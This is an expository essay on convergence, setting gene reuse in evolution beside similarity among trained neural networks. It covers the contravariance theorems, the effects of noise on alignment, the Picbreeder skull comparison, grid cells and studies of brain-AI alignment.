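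Flower colour shows a different kind of limit. Nine enzymes make the pigments called anthocyanins, and a change to any of them would alter the strength of the colour. Researchers have found 37 spontaneous mutations of this sort in the genes for the enzymes and 32 in genes that regulate them. Yet all seven of the colour differences they mapped that had evolved in nature came from changes in regulatory genes. If each had come from a random one of those 69 mutations, all seven would be regulatory about once in 200 times. One possible reason is that a faulty enzyme affects every part of the plant that uses it, while a regulatory change can be confined to the flower.

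Shared genes matter most when close relatives inherit the same useful variant. *Eda* is the main gene involved in every known case where freshwater sticklebacks have lost most of their armour plates, although mutations in several related genes have similar effects in mammals. The ancestral sticklebacks probably already carried the *Eda* variant, so this is partly what Stern calls collateral evolution.

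### How often evolution reuses a gene

To estimate how common such reuse is, Conte and colleagues searched 1,612 publications and found 25 that had tested the genetics of a trait already known to have evolved repeatedly in the wild. They measured the overlap between two lineages as

overlap = sum over genes of the smaller of p₁ and p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of the trait's change that a gene accounts for in each lineage. Suppose one gene accounts for 60% of the change in one species and 80% in another, and the rest comes from genes that the two species don't share. The overlap is 0.6.

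Some of the studies crossed the changed form with the ancestral form and searched the whole genome for the genes responsible. The others tested only a gene that the researchers already suspected.

| Comparison | Overlap in crosses | Overlap in candidate-gene studies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Populations with the same ancestral form | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Lineages with different ancestral forms | 0.24 | 0.51 |
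| Youngest common ancestors | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |
| Common ancestors about 100 million years old | About 0.1 | About 0.4 |

We would expect an overlap of 0.32 if the gene used in each lineage were drawn at random from about three equally suitable genes (1 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 3.1). For many traits, far more than three genes could produce the change.

The decline with age has two likely causes. Distant relatives share fewer of the variants present in their common ancestor. Their genomes have also had longer to diverge, so a mutation that helps one lineage may be useless or harmful in the other. Conte and colleagues found that the decline was gradual, with no sudden break between parallel and convergent evolution.

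The figures are rough. The decline was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, one-tailed test). Researchers may be less likely to publish a study in which their candidate gene played no part, which would inflate the second column. In some of the crosses, the researchers had only narrowed the cause to a stretch of DNA, and two lineages could have used different genes within it.

*Parallel evolution of integrated craniofacial traits in trophic specialist pupfishes* reports that five of six significant stretches of DNA (83%) had parallel effects in fish from different lakes. This fits well with the estimate of about 80% that Conte and colleagues found for the closest relatives. The paper calls its result much higher than the 32–55% that they found overall, but those percentages are averages over lineages of all ages.

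Distant lineages can evolve the same trait with different genes, so a fall in gene reuse doesn't imply a fall in convergence. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* discusses the decline in gene reuse alongside Vermeij's survey of major innovations, from which he concluded that convergence has probably been frequent throughout the history of life. The two results are compatible because Vermeij counted traits rather than genes.

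### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

For neural networks, the best-known proposal is Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions will be more alike. For example, there are 256 possible rules for answering eight yes-or-no questions. If the task fixes three of the answers, 32 rules remain, and if it fixes six, only four do. However, a network can compute the same rule in many ways, so reducing the number of possible rules does not necessarily reduce the number of possible mechanisms.

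*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a Harvard test of the principle. The team trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 networks from different seeds in each comparison. The four tasks were remembering the state of several switches, comparing a value with an earlier one, generating a regular wave, and tracking position from one's own movements. They made the tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the time a network had to remember something, or giving the network an additional objective.

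All the networks learned their training task about equally well. The researchers then compared the networks' behaviour, dynamics and weights. They tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training and measured how much the results varied. They also compared how the networks' internal activity changed over time, and measured the distance between their weight matrices after accounting for differences in the order of their neurons.

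| Change | Dynamics | Behaviour on longer sequences | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More similar | More similar | More different |
| Stronger feature learning | More similar | More different | More different |
| Wider network | More similar | More similar | More similar |
| Pressure towards sparse or low-rank weights | More similar | More similar | More similar |

Feature learning here means that a network reshapes its internal activity to suit the task instead of relying on the random features it started with. Harder tasks led to more feature learning, which requires the weights to move further from their random starting values. This may be one reason the weights of different networks end up further apart. But stronger feature learning by itself made behaviour on longer sequences less consistent, whereas harder tasks made it more consistent, so harder tasks must also affect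 behaviour in some other way.

The results for dynamics support the contravariance principle, but the result for wider networks is hard to reconcile with a simple version of it. A wide network has more possible solutions than a narrow one, since it can compute whatever the narrow one does and leave its extra neurons unused, yet wide networks ended up more alike. Convergence therefore depends on which solutions training tends to reach, as well as how many exist.

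*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if its activity was linearly predictable from that of earlier networks. The new networks still learned standard neuroscience tasks, but they held information in continually changing patterns of activity rather than in the fixed points that recurrent networks usually use. Some did better than the usual solutions in difficult, unfamiliar conditions. The tasks therefore permit other solutions, and the usual one is common because ordinary training favours it.

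A network's starting weights can also affect which solution it reaches. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that the type of solution a two-neuron network reached depended on its initial connections. In larger networks, tests beyond the training range revealed differences between solutions that were not apparent from ordinary performance.

### The contravariance theorems

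*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) states the principle mathematically. In the paper's terms, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, converts the activity of one into that of the other. They are strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from order and scale. Weak alignment normally allows a rotation that mixes the neurons, but the first theorem gives conditions that rule this out.

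The argument is easiest to follow with ReLU neurons, whose output bends where their input crosses zero. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned just before a layer of ReLUs and again just before the next one. No linear map can remove a bend or move it to different inputs, so both networks must bend at the same inputs. If the second network's neurons were rotated mixtures of the first's, they would bend at different inputs, so the neurons must match individually.

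This applies only to neurons that the task uses. For a ReLU, this means that its input crosses zero on some examples and that the next layer reads its output. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's hardness by m, the smallest number of used neurons in a layer with which a network of the given design can reach a given loss. If the layer has d neurons, then

share of neurons that match ≥ m ÷ d.

If a task needs at least 60 neurons, that guarantees a match for 60% of a 100-neuron layer but only 6% of a 1,000-neuron layer.

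The second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer and concludes that the earlier layers align too, one after another, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. But it also requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron in a layer duplicates what others do. Any exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version:

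share of neurons that match to accuracy θ ≥ 1 − e² × (L₁ × L₂ × …)² ÷ [(1 − θ)² × d].

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer, and each L limits how much larger the mismatch can become one layer further back. Suppose d is 1,000, θ is 0.9, e is 0.1 and every L is 2. The formula then guarantees that 98% of neurons match two layers back, but it gives no guarantee five layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the L's for real networks, so nobody knows how far back the guarantee extends.

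Yamins and Nayebi suggest that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They define hardness as the number of neurons a task requires, which may have little to do with how difficult people find it. Training might also favour the exceptional weights for which convergence fails, though they see no reason to expect this.

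Minimality is the most doubtful condition. Yamins and Nayebi think brains may be close to minimal because spare neurons use energy. But when Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues evolved brains to detect motion, the brains gained gates that the task did not require.

Language models don't seem to fit the strong prediction either. According to the theory, a transformer's neurons should match across networks, but the shared list of numbers that passes between its layers need not. This could explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no preferred axes in vision transformers, since Yamins and Nayebi say the tests measured that list. But Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons and found that only about 1% of those in the larger GPT-2 had close counterparts in networks trained from other random seeds. Either these networks are far from minimal, or they are not aligned closely enough for the theorems to apply.

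Yamins and Nayebi cite the Harvard study as support, and attribute the differences in weights in that study to neurons that are reordered, rescaled, redundant or unused. Reordering cannot explain the differences, because the Harvard measure allowed for it. Redundant and unused neurons could explain them, but a network with many such neurons is not minimal.

### Noise and the amount of data

Even with the same task and design, two networks may differ because their data contained different errors. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied this first in two-layer linear networks, where they could calculate the answer. A fixed linear rule generated the correct outputs, and random noise was added to them. Two networks then learned from separate sets of examples. Let s be the strength of the signal divided by that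 of the noise, and α the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation between the two networks' representations is

s ÷ [s + 1/(α − 1)] if α is above 1, and

αs ÷ [s + 1/(1 − α)] if α is below 1.

| Examples per input dimension (α) | Correlation when s = 1 | Correlation when s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
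| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A cleaner signal always makes the two networks more similar, but more data can make them less similar. Similarity is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where each network is just flexible enough to fit every training example, including the noise. Fitting them all requires extreme weights, which depend on the particular noise in that network's data. With many more examples, the noise averages out and both networks approach the true rule.

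The formula assumes that both sets of inputs vary along the same directions and that training starts from small weights, but simulations agreed with it. Umar and Laio then trained ReLU networks, as well as convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. They measured how well the closeness of two inputs in one network predicted their closeness in the other. Alignment again fell with noise and dipped near the threshold, though it no longer fell to zero in the ReLU networks.

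Better-aligned networks did not always predict better. With plenty of data, linear networks trained at different signal strengths had the same error on new examples, but those trained with a stronger signal were more closely aligned. With very little data, a stronger signal increased alignment but made predictions worse. Part of the added error may be due to scale, because a stronger signal means larger outputs, so a poorly trained network can make larger errors. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between networks as a sign that they are right.

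### The same image from two kinds of search

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that gave exactly the same output but had reached it in very different ways. Its main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that received a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors chose the parents of the next generation from 15 images, without having to aim for a particular picture. Mutation could change a network's weights or add neurons.

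The researchers rearranged the network that produced the skull into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers by gradient descent, starting from random weights, and it learned to produce a practically identical skull. Each neuron responds to every pixel, so the researchers could display its activity as an image and see how each network built up the picture.

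In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the picture became symmetrical only at the output, and the images before it were mostly irregular patchworks. Changing one weight in the bred network might make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured" because it handles the two halves of the picture separately, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another.

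A rotation does not seem to explain the difference. The trained network still looked disorganized when the researchers also examined the directions in which activity varied most and changed many weights at once in random directions. It also looked disorganized when they used only ReLU neurons.

The comparison does not show that gradient descent caused the disorder, because the two searches also differed in whether they had a target, whether the network could grow and whether people guided them. The bred network also had an advantage, because people had selected the skull from images that networks of this kind could already make, while the trained network had to reproduce an image found by a different search. Gradient descent could not reproduce the skull at all with the bred network's original, irregular design. Kumar and colleagues examined only three images in depth and chose which weight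 changes to show, although they published the full set. They expect that evolution towards a single fixed target would often produce the same disorder.

If so, the important difference would be between reaching a fixed target and building on a series of earlier successes. Researchers could test this by evolving some networks towards the finished skull and training others on each of the skull's ancestors in turn. The difference between the two skull networks doesn't contradict the zippering theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply to networks with redundant parts.

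### Agreement that researchers build in

Convergence is weaker evidence for a common cause if researchers built part of the shared structure into the network. The sense of smell is a fairly strong case of convergence, and it shows how to distinguish similarities that have a common cause from those the researchers built in. *Olfactory coding from the periphery to higher brain centers* describes how, in both insects and mammals, sensory neurons with the same type of receptor send their signals to the same small cluster, called a glomerulus (fruit flies have 52).

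Artificial networks trained to classify odours have developed the same arrangement of connections as the fly's olfactory system. Inputs from each type of receptor converged on one unit, and these units connected sparsely and without an obvious pattern to a larger layer. When the networks also had to learn which odours were innately attractive or repellent, they formed a separate pathway for that. Training produced these connections without the biological mechanisms that build them in an animal. But ordinary training adjusts only the weights, so designers must choose the number of layers and their sizes. If they copy these from the fly, the larger layer is not evidence of convergence.

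The dispute about grid cells has been sharper. These are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. They may help the animal work out where it is from its own movements, a process called path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like responses in networks for navigation and even for tasks unrelated to space, with the qualification that these appeared "under a proper setting of training parameters".

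*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, shows how much those settings can matter. In one of the first studies, the grids were often square. In another, critics found the supposed grid cells no more grid-like than smoothed noise. A third produced hexagonal grids in separate groups, as in the brain, but its designers had built in the groups. Others obtained hexagonal grids by training networks to predict the activity of place cells, neurons that each respond to one location. They gave each artificial place cell a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition. This shape favours patterns with a particular spacing, so part of the grid's structure was already built into the training target.

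Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete argued in a 2022 paper, *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, that the grid cells came from such choices rather than from training on path integration alone. A reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, defended a theory of which choices should produce them. Both sides therefore accept that the choices matter, but they disagree about whether the choices are reasonable assumptions about the brain or adjustments that made the models fit. For the place-cell targets, the answer depends largely on whether real place cells have that ring of inhibition. The review takes a favourable view of path integration, and concludes that several kinds of recurrent network trained on it do form a group of grid cells.

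### Comparing AI models with brains

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim of convergence. It compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received human-written captions of them. More capable models matched the brain activity more closely, as measured by CKA. The correlation between capability and brain alignment was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

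This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the language models were fine-tuned versions of others in the sample, such as a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Related models may score alike because of common ancestry, just as related species do, so 36 models provide fewer than 36 independent tests. Biologists routinely use a family tree to correct for shared ancestry.

Another concern is that the measure, CKA, can rise with a network's width by chance alone, as Gröger and colleagues showed, and more capable language models tend to be wider. In the brain study, the language models' scores were almost perfectly correlated from one person to another, at 0.997 or above. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of universal principles, but it could also arise if the scores depended mainly on a property of the models, such as width.

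Architecture and training data can also produce a match between networks and brains. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. The models learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, which already reflect what human brains notice and how they categorize the world. Squid eyes, by contrast, evolved without comparable access to human eyes. A stronger test would compare models that differ only in their training data, with some of that data recorded without a person choosing its contents.

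Shen and colleagues also followed one family of language models and one of vision models through training. Brain alignment rose before performance did, and they suggest it may be a necessary step towards higher ability. But the order alone doesn't show that. Early alignment may simply reflect the structure of the images, which is partly how Kapoor and colleagues explained the early similarity between their image classifiers. To test whether brain-like representations are necessary, researchers would have to suppress them during training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention in BERT, and see whether the models still became as capable.
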